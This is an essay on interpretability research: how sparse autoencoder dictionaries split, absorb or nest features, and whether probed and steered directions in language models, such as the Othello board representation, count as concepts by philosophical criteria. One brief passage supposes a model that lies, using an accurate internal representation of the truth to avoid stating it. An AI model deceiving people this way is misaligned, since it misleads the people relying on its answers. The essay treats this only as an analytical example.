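In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) set out three conditions for the right set of categories, which they call *canonical*. It would have to be unique, with no alternative versions; complete, with nothing missing; and atomic, with no category that divides into simpler ones.

The researchers tested completeness by moving latents between dictionaries of different sizes. They mainly used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, which ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary improves a smaller one's reconstructions, it contributes new information. If it makes them worse, the smaller dictionary already represented much the same information and now counts it twice. In practice, they sorted most latents by how similar their directions were to those in the smaller dictionary,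 since this roughly predicted whether adding a latent would improve reconstruction.

Both kinds were common, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, and the larger ones used part of their capacity to describe information the smaller ones already captured, with more specialised latents. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) report that the share of new latents is only a third when the dictionary doubles in size.

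Leask and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder's latents are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. Many latents broke down into recognisable parts. For example, a latent for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and others.

The sparsity penalty can cause a single latent to represent a combination of features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe every coloured shape, but needs two active latents for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The second dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

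Leask and colleagues show that the Einstein latent isn't atomic, but this doesn't mean that the model lacks a category for Einstein. The model can use a category that shares components with others. The emotion vectors share a component for pleasantness, for instance, but this doesn't make "desperate" and "nervous" interchangeable.

To test whether separate training runs produce the same categories, Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their one-layer model from different random starting points and matched each latent in one with the most similar latent in the other. The median correlation between the activities of matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons. Many categories therefore recur, though the poorer matches may come from dictionaries that split the same category in different ways.

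### The word that "starts with S" leaves out

A latent can also have a gap that doesn't correspond to any sensible narrower category. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one while studying how Gemma 2 2B represents the first letter of a word. One latent was active on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". The model could spell "short", and a linear probe could read its first letter from the activations.

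The dictionary also had a latent for the word "short", which encoded the missing information instead. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*. It can happen whenever one category implies another, because leaving the general latent inactive reduces the sparsity penalty.

Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions p and c, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is p + c. If each direction has its own latent, both latents must have an activity of 1 to reproduce this activation. An absorbing latent with direction (p + c)/√2 can reproduce it by itself with an activity of √2. The table gives the penalties in units of λ.

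| Word | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "snake", which has no latent of its own here | One active, penalty 1 | One active, penalty 1 |
| "short" | Two active, penalty 2 | One active, penalty √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, so the training favours absorption.

In Gemma, the direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main S latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active on its word as the main latent usually was, so it contributed about as much to the activation along the probe's direction.

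Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the model used this contribution. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set one latent at a time to zero. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for S. After they removed the probe's direction from that latent, zeroing the rest of it had no significant effect.

Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones. Its extent depends on how common the absorbed cases are. In a simulation, a general feature was present in 25% of the inputs and a narrower one in 5%, always together with the general one. The latent for the general feature did not activate on any of these shared cases, so it missed a fifth of the inputs that contained the feature. When the two features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered both perfectly. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse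 Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes the same pattern in other simulations, where ordinary autoencoders can recover the true features but fail in characteristic ways when the features form a hierarchy.

Changing the sparsity doesn't remove the problem. In the public Gemma dictionaries, first-letter latents tended to be specific but insensitive when the dictionary was very sparse, and sensitive but unspecific when it was less sparse. None of the dictionaries matched the linear probe. Absorption could also partly explain why Hardy and Padó found no latent that detected errors across all the grammatical phenomena they tested, since more specialised latents may have taken over parts of a general category.

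### Dictionaries with several levels

Bussmann and colleagues tried to prevent absorption by training nested dictionaries, which they named after Matryoshka dolls. The first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them must do so, and so on up to the whole dictionary. If x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the main part of the loss is

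loss = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², summed over the chosen sizes m

In their main experiments, they enforce sparsity by limiting the number of active latents. An early latent that left a gap would now increase the training loss, because the small dictionary has no specialised latent to fill it.

Their example of such a gap comes from a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words and names, such as "she", "girl", "Sue" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which now had its own latent. The model presumably still treated Lily as a girl's name, since only the autoencoder had changed.

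In a simulation with a known hierarchy, the nested dictionary kept its general latents active when the narrower ones were active, while an ordinary dictionary did not. On Gemma 2 2B, nested dictionaries had less absorption than ordinary ones and did better when researchers used their latents as probes or removed them to erase a concept. Their reconstructions were slightly less accurate.

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) built the hierarchy into the autoencoder by assigning each narrower latent a parent and letting it be active only when its parent is. They first showed that this rule isn't enough. In one dictionary, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was always weakly active when a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was, so the rule would classify political parties under time. A latent that had no clear meaning and was active on 20% of all tokens also qualified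 as the parent of many others.

They therefore added a second condition, that the directions of both parent and child must resemble the direction of the child's concept, which they estimated with a linear probe. The political latent failed this condition. They trained their autoencoder with a loss that encourages this condition. It found many more pairs that met both conditions than earlier types of autoencoder did, and it matched or exceeded the best of them on absorption.

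The design guarantees part of this success, because an assigned child can't be active without its parent. A tidy tree is therefore not evidence that the model organises its categories as a tree. The second condition is more informative, because it compares the pair with the model's activations.

### What the training objective prefers

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, regardless of the model. One condition is that no latent may be active only when another is. A faithful hierarchy breaks this rule, since "algebra" should be active only when "mathematics" is. An ordinary autoencoder will therefore tend to split "mathematics" into its branches or leave the "mathematics" latent off when "algebra" is active. Categories that exclude each other, such as "mammal"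 and "fish", can easily satisfy the conditions.

Dorrell concludes that splitting is not evidence that a model lacks hierarchies. The argument is also a reason to doubt that splitting will stop at a set of true features. In the limit of an extremely wide dictionary, the best solution has a separate latent for every direction in which an activation points. No real dictionary comes near this limit, but the result implies that larger dictionaries can keep producing finer categories as long as the data contain any differences.

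The size of the penalty matters as well as the size of the dictionary. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when one general latent is cheaper than several specific ones. Suppose k members of a family, such as apple and pear, are present together. Each has the direction

u_i = v + α r_i

where v is what the family shares, r_i is what is peculiar to the member, and α is the size of that peculiar part. All these directions are at right angles, and v and r_i have length 1. The penalty is now λ for each active latent, whatever its activity.

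Using a latent for each member costs kλ and leaves no error. Using only the shared direction costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The general latent is therefore cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With two members and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5.

| Penalty λ | Two specific latents (2λ) | One general latent (λ + 0.5) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Specific |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | General |

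The activation is the same in both rows, so only the researcher's choice of λ changes the grain. If only one member is present, the specific latent always gives the lower loss, because each option uses a single latent but the general latent leaves an error. This may help explain why splitting is so common, since a single token rarely refers to several fruits.

Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean the use of a single general latent, but Chanin and colleagues use it for almost the reverse, when a specific latent takes over from a general one. Zhang and colleagues' formula doesn't cover dictionaries that mix the two kinds of latent, which they analyse separately. In simulations, trained autoencoders switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

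They then tested the theory on Pythia 160M, using families of nouns from WordNet. They measured how much better the dictionary matched a family's shared direction than its members' directions. This difference should be smaller for families with a higher threshold. Its correlation with the theory's estimate of the threshold was −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another, and randomly assembled families did not reproduce these correlations. The theory therefore seems to describe something about real dictionaries, at least in one small model.

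### Several grains in one activation

Given these results, researchers cannot safely infer the grain of a model's categories directly from a dictionary. When they change the number of latents, the sparsity penalty or the nesting, the dictionary's categories become finer, coarser or hierarchical, even though the model stays the same.

But the model can also make a distinction at several grains at once. When it reads "short", its activation contains both the identity of the word and the fact that it begins with S, and Chanin and colleagues showed that the information about the first letter affects its answer about spelling. Similarly, the three base64 latents shared most of their effects on the next token but differed in how strongly they predicted digits. In both cases, the coarse and fine distinctions influence the output, and the method determines which of them gets a latent and where that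 latent has gaps.

Steering with a latent doesn't always reveal its grain. When Zhang and colleagues added a family's shared direction to Pythia's activations, the family's name became more likely. Adding the direction of a single member had the same median effect. So if steering with a latent makes "fruit" more likely, the latent could be for fruit or just for apples. Measuring whether the probability of "apple" rises more than that of "pear" would help distinguish the two.

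Chanin and colleagues' experiment on "short" is a better template for such tests, because it removed the general part of a specific latent and left the rest in place. But the experiment required a probe fitted to words labelled by their first letter. An autoencoder can suggest a category nobody had thought to look for, such as base64 strings that contain ordinary text, but testing its grain still requires labelled examples. For base64, a researcher could encode ordinary text and random data, match the strings for length and proportions of letters and digits, and check whether the third latent still distinguishes the two kinds.

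## Whether passing the tests shows that a model has concepts

Suppose a direction labelled "danger" passed every test described so far. It responds to danger rather than to unpleasantness or large numbers, and it does so for gas leaks as well as overdoses. Removing it harms only the model's judgments of danger. Researchers would then know the grain and generality of one internal category, but many philosophers would still hesitate to call it a concept.

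People who hesitate to conclude that a model has concepts when it passes the tests would not all have the same reason. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces many disputes about what models can do to unstated assumptions, including assumptions about what words such as "understanding" mean. "Concept" is another such word, and philosophers have attached several different requirements to it.

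### Recombining the parts of a thought

In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the *generality constraint*, under which anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" must also be able to think "a is G" and "b is F". For example, someone who can think that the gas leak is dangerous and that the soup is salty must also be able to think that the soup is dangerous. If they couldn't, they would have a response to gas leaks but would lack the concept of danger.

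Evans's constraint requires more generality than transfer tests measure. A probe that transfers from overdoses to gas leaks shows that one readout works for both. The constraint also covers combinations that nobody has had a reason to consider, and it applies to "soup" as much as to "dangerous".

Philosophers disagree about how much recombination to require. *The generality of particular thought* (2010) objects to two arguments for Evans's full constraint and defends a weaker constraint. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019) applies Evans's constraint to a simple learning program. The program gives every object it can represent a label, which is a value of some variable, such as a colour, so each label applies to many objects. The paper counts this as partial recombination, which falls short of Evans's constraint but resembles what the philosopher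 Peter Carruthers considers enough for conceptual thought.

A language model can write "the soup is dangerous", but the sentence doesn't show that the model used the same internal category as it did for the gas leak. The antonym experiments provide more direct evidence. Vectors from English antonym questions steered models towards Spanish antonyms, so the relation combined with a language that was not in the original examples. A broader test would combine many subjects with many properties, fit a probe for each property on some of the combinations, and then probe and steer on the others.

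### Thinking about what is absent

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp emphasises *stimulus-independence*, the ability to use a concept when nothing in the surroundings calls for it. For example, people can plan for rain on a dry day. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) point out in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* that the thought "if it were raining" is about rain precisely when there is none.

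It is unclear what this condition requires of a language model. A model that only processes text never encounters a gas leak, so it meets the condition trivially if the stimulus is the thing itself. If the stimulus is the prompt, the model seems to fail trivially, because everything it computes depends on the text it receives.

A more useful test would check whether a model activates a category because a problem requires it, when the text neither names nor describes that category. For example, a model asked to choose a stove for a camping trip might activate "danger" when cooking inside the tent comes up, before any mention of risk. Steering can't provide this evidence, because the researcher causes the activation.

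### What a category is about

A frog snaps at small dark things that fly past, and most of them are flies. The detector in its brain might represent flies, food or small dark moving things. Philosophers call this the *indeterminacy of content*.

A crossed design alone can't settle whether a frog's detector represents flies or small dark moving things, even though this looks like a question about grain. If a researcher threw a small dark pellet past the frog, the frog would probably snap at it. This would show that the detector responds to small dark moving things whether or not they are food. But the detector could still represent flies and be responding to the pellet by mistake. To choose between these descriptions, the researcher needs to know which responses count as errors.

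The same problem affects experiments on models. The Golden Gate Bridge latent was weakly active on other landmarks. Either it represents something broader than the bridge, or it represents the bridge and sometimes activates in error. Probing and steering can map the latent's responses in detail without showing which is correct.

One common solution appeals to history. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, adopts the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, in which content depends on what made the behaviour persist. Frogs kept snapping because the things they caught were flies, or were nutritious, not because they were small and dark, so snapping at a pellet is an error. The account rules out "small dark moving thing", but it doesn't decide between "fly" and "food", since catching flies fed the frogs.

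For a language model, training takes the place of evolution. Williams argues that next-token prediction rewards probable text whether or not it is true, while training on human ratings can reward answers for being true. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków but most people kept writing "Warsaw". A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", but a model trained to give accurate answers would be wrong to give the same answer. On this view, two models with identical activations could differ in what counts as an error, and no probe could detect the difference.

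### Categories that do the work of concepts

Beckmann and Queloz argue that some features in language models are working analogues of concepts. In their view, a concept's basic function is to connect the different ways the same thing can appear. Besides the Golden Gate Bridge feature, they cite one for transit infrastructure that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Another responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley face, and to lines of graphics code that draw eyes.

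Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that such features only correlate with things in the world, as some internal variables will in any system that predicts text efficiently, and that correlation does not make a feature about those things. They reply that amplifying the bridge latent changed what the model wrote, so the latent is a cause of the output. They add that training can give a feature the function of representing something, so the model can apply the feature incorrectly.

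The steering result supports only part of this reply. The researchers raised the latent far above its normal range, so the result does not show that the model relies on the latent to answer ordinary questions about the bridge. Setting the latent to zero while the model answers such questions, and matched questions about other bridges, would test this.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a more demanding account of representation. An internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

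1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system can use that information.
3. Using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
4. The state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman claims only that these conditions are jointly sufficient, and leaves open whether representations that meet them are concepts.

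Williams also requires the system to exploit its internal state, but adds that the system must do well at its task because its internal structure matches something relevant to that task. Yetman rejects this condition because a person who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost but still has a map of Toronto.

This disagreement matters for models that lie. A model may need an accurate representation of the truth in order to avoid stating it, so the same representation could explain both its honest answers and its lies. The lies count as failures if the model's task is to inform people, but not if its task is to deceive them.

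Williams proposes an experiment to find out which of two similar structures explains a model's success. A model's activations for countries and cities might match the facts about capitals, or they might match how often the names appear together in text. The two probably differ for Australia and Nigeria, which people often mention with Sydney and Lagos, neither of which is a capital. A researcher could shift the activations to fit one structure better, then the other, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Improvement means more accurate predictions for a model trained only on text, and more appropriate and true answers for one trained on human ratings.

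Williams describes a partial precedent. Chen and colleagues (2023) fitted probes for latitude and longitude to two models, then pushed the activations for a city away from its correct coordinates. This made the models much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing them towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly. The experiment did not include a rival structure based on word statistics, so it shows that the direction found by the probes affects the models' answers, but not that geography is the best description of that direction.

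### Fodor's criteria as tests

Lovering and Pavlick designed four tests based on Jerry Fodor's philosophical theory of concepts. Fodor held that concepts cause other mental events, apply to things in the world, serve as parts of thoughts and of one another, are often learned, and can be shared between people. Lovering and Pavlick left out learning, which they considered uncontroversial for neural networks, and tested parts of the other conditions.

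They tested five networks that process images, so their results apply to language models only by analogy. They invented 18 categories with names such as "dax" and "blick", each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A "dax", for instance, was a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges.

| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The label depends on the visual properties that define the category | Passed, with about 98% accuracy |
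| Reusable types | A probe for "vertical" fitted to some categories also works on others | Passed, with about 75% accuracy in the harder version |
| Modularity | Deleting layout leaves shape and edge readable | Mostly passed |
| Causality | Deleting layout stops the system from telling categories apart by layout | Failed, with accuracy far above chance |

The grounding result was weaker when colour predicted the category during training. When 99% of the training images in each category had the same colour, the pretrained networks correctly labelled about 75% of images on which colour no longer helped. Guessing would give 5.6%.

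The failure on causality may be a fault of the method. Lovering and Pavlick deleted directions with iterative null space projection, which earlier experiments used on part of speech in BERT, but they reported results after only one round. If a network encodes layout along several directions, one round leaves some of them in place. Further rounds damaged every property, including those the researchers wanted to keep.

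The labels also came from linear classifiers that the researchers had fitted to the networks' outputs, so the failure shows that these classifiers did not depend on the deleted direction. It gives little evidence about what the networks themselves do with layout. A better test of whether a network uses layout would be to delete it in a middle layer and then run the remaining layers.

### A model that learned Othello

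The board game Othello is useful for comparing these requirements because the correct state of the board is always known. Players take turns placing a disc, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of one or more of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no board or rules given. After training, the model's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

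The model had not simply memorised the games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. On a test set that included those games, this copy's preferred move was illegal only 0.02% of the time. Yetman cites this result against the view that language models look up stored answers.

To test whether the model represented the board, Li and colleagues fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time at the model's best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained model.

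In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) attributed the difference to the change of labels described earlier. Linear probes reached 75% accuracy with the labels "black" and "white", and 99.6% with "mine" and "yours".

A linear probe for colour fails because the relation between colour and ownership reverses on every turn. A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is. Negation caused the same kind of reversal for truth probes. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the others would be right about 76% of the time, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured. A probe with a hidden layer does better because it can combine ownership with whose turn it is.

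Both groups also edited the activations to represent a board with one square changed, then compared the model's highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on that board. The table gives the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves among the highest-ranked moves and legal moves missing from them.

| Edit | No intervention | Li and colleagues' method | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
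| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The method also worked for boards that could never occur in a real game. This is strong evidence that the model uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

The model may not rely only on its internal board to find legal moves. From about halfway through a game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct set of moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often as the game went on. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the internal board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model seems to use more than one method.

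### Which positions the model treats alike

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the grain of the board representation by training models on new tasks. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model further on 100 labelled move sequences, and recorded its answers for other sequences. They repeated this process with 100 sets of random labels.

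Different sequences can lead to the same board. If the model relies on the board, it should give the same answer to two such sequences whatever the labels are, and its answers for different boards should vary independently. Before rescaling, the two scores are

same-board score = P(same answer | same board)

different-board score = 1 − P(same answer | different boards)

After rescaling, a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is uninformative. Both scores are needed because a model that always gave the same answer would get a perfect same-board score.

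A model of the same general type as Li and colleagues' scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. An untrained version scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to play Othello had therefore not made the model more consistent about identical boards, and it had made the model worse at telling different ones apart.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the model was grouping boards by their legal moves. The different-board score was 0.458 for pairs of boards with discs in different places but the same legal moves, and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. The gap appeared in all five network types they tested. This suggests that the models tended to use a coarser category than "same board" for new tasks, but they did not ignore the other differences, since 0.458 is well above zero.

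This need not conflict with the probing results. A probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, whereas this test shows which differences the model relies on most readily when it learns from a few examples. The test positions also came from openings of at most ten moves, so the result may not hold later in the game.

Vafa and colleagues' own results show that the model had learned more than legal moves. After further training to judge which colour had more discs, the model that had learned Othello was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for the one that had not. A list of legal moves doesn't reveal which colour is ahead. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found up to 99% accuracy when they matched internal features to the board without labels. The features were very similar across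 models. These results strengthen the evidence that such models learn the board, but they don't test how the models group positions in a new task.

### Whether "mine" is a concept

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have genuine internal representations, using the Othello model as a case study. They consider five conditions on representations from philosophical theories: the states must carry information, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five, but leave open whether models have beliefs and desires.

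The Othello model seems to meet Yetman's four conditions. Its activations carry information about the board, and edits to that information change its moves appropriately, even on impossible boards. It also largely meets Williams's, because it plays legal moves partly by tracking where the discs are. The late-game results suggest that this tracking explains less of its success towards the end.

Recombination, the ability to think "a is F", "b is F" and so on, is harder to assess. The model can represent any of the 60 playable squares as "mine", but Nanda and colleagues' probe has separate weights for every square. The results are therefore compatible with either a single category, "mine", that combines with each square, or 60 unrelated categories such as "D3 is mine". To distinguish them, a researcher could use half the squares to look for a rule that turns the direction for a square into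 the direction for "mine" on that square, then test the rule on the other half.

These experiments provide no evidence of stimulus-independence. The model tracks the game in its prompt, and the researchers did not test whether it also represents boards that might arise later.

The content of "mine" is also indeterminate. It might mean "belongs to the player about to move" or "can form the far end of a trap". Under the rules of Othello, a disc has one of these properties exactly when it has the other, so no set of positions can vary them independently. The training history doesn't settle the question either, because both properties explain equally well why the representation led to correct predictions.

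It is easier to test whether the model represents the board at all, or only the legal moves. A researcher could take the version trained to judge which colour is ahead and edit its representation of a disc whose colour affects the correct answer but not the legal moves. If the model's answer changed, the model would be using that representation for more than predicting moves.

### Applying a category and acquiring one

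All these experiments examine categories that a model has already learned. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, argues that using a category successfully does not show that the model could learn another one like it.

Wu imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. Both can answer every question about which places connect and which route is shortest, including questions that the mapmaker never considered. They then receive reports on whether each of the 15 possible connections exists in a new environment. One system records the reports as a new map, and the other keeps its old map. No number of questions about the old map could have revealed this difference.

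The same applies to categories. In another of Wu's examples, devices may have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, and a category depends on one of six possible rules, such as "trigger and charge" or "(trigger or gate) and charge". A system that applies the old rule perfectly to all 16 kinds of device might be unable to work out a new rule from labelled examples, even if it can adopt any rule that someone states in full. Learning from a definition and learning from examples are therefore separate abilities, as are choosing which examples to ask about and remembering the rule later.

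Wu applies this to a claim by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who took the Othello experiments as evidence that language models build world models and, to some extent, understand the world. Wu accepts that the model has a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. But the experiments do not show that the trained model could infer the rules of another game from examples. Training did produce a representation of an unfamiliar game, but it relied on millions of games and an algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, neither of which is part of the finished model.

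Much of the evidence about language models has the same limit. For example, a function vector can carry antonymy, a relation that the model inferred from a few examples but had probably already learned in training. Wu finds better evidence of acquisition in ARC, a set of puzzles in which a system must work out a rule from a few pairs of inputs and outputs. When a program solves such a puzzle by searching through a model's suggestions, Wu credits the whole system rather than the model alone.

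Wu's devices could also be used to study a language model's internal categories. Given the six candidate rules, six labelled devices are enough to identify the correct one, which leaves ten kinds of device for testing. A researcher could give the rule in some prompts and the six examples in others, then check whether the model's answers about the remaining devices depend on the same direction in both cases.

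### Evidence and definitions

Experiments could settle several of these questions, including whether "mine" is one category or 60, whether a model's answers about capitals depend on geography or on word statistics, and whether a model can form a new category from examples and use it in combinations it has not seen. A more complete method of deletion might also reverse the result of Lovering and Pavlick's failed test of causality.

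Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same results. Someone who defines concepts by Evans's full constraint will require far more recombination than someone who accepts a weaker version. No experiment can decide whether a prompt counts as a stimulus in Camp's sense, or whether a model's training history should determine what its categories are about. Wu's distinction separates two abilities but leaves open which of them a concept requires.

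Comparing models with people does not provide a definition either. *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, a reply to commentators on a book about human concepts, allows that many features of human conceptual thinking could be important without being necessary for having concepts. Two philosophers might therefore disagree about whether "mine" is a concept with a very narrow use or a board-tracking category that falls short of a concept. If they agreed on the experimental results, they would make the same predictions about how the model plays.
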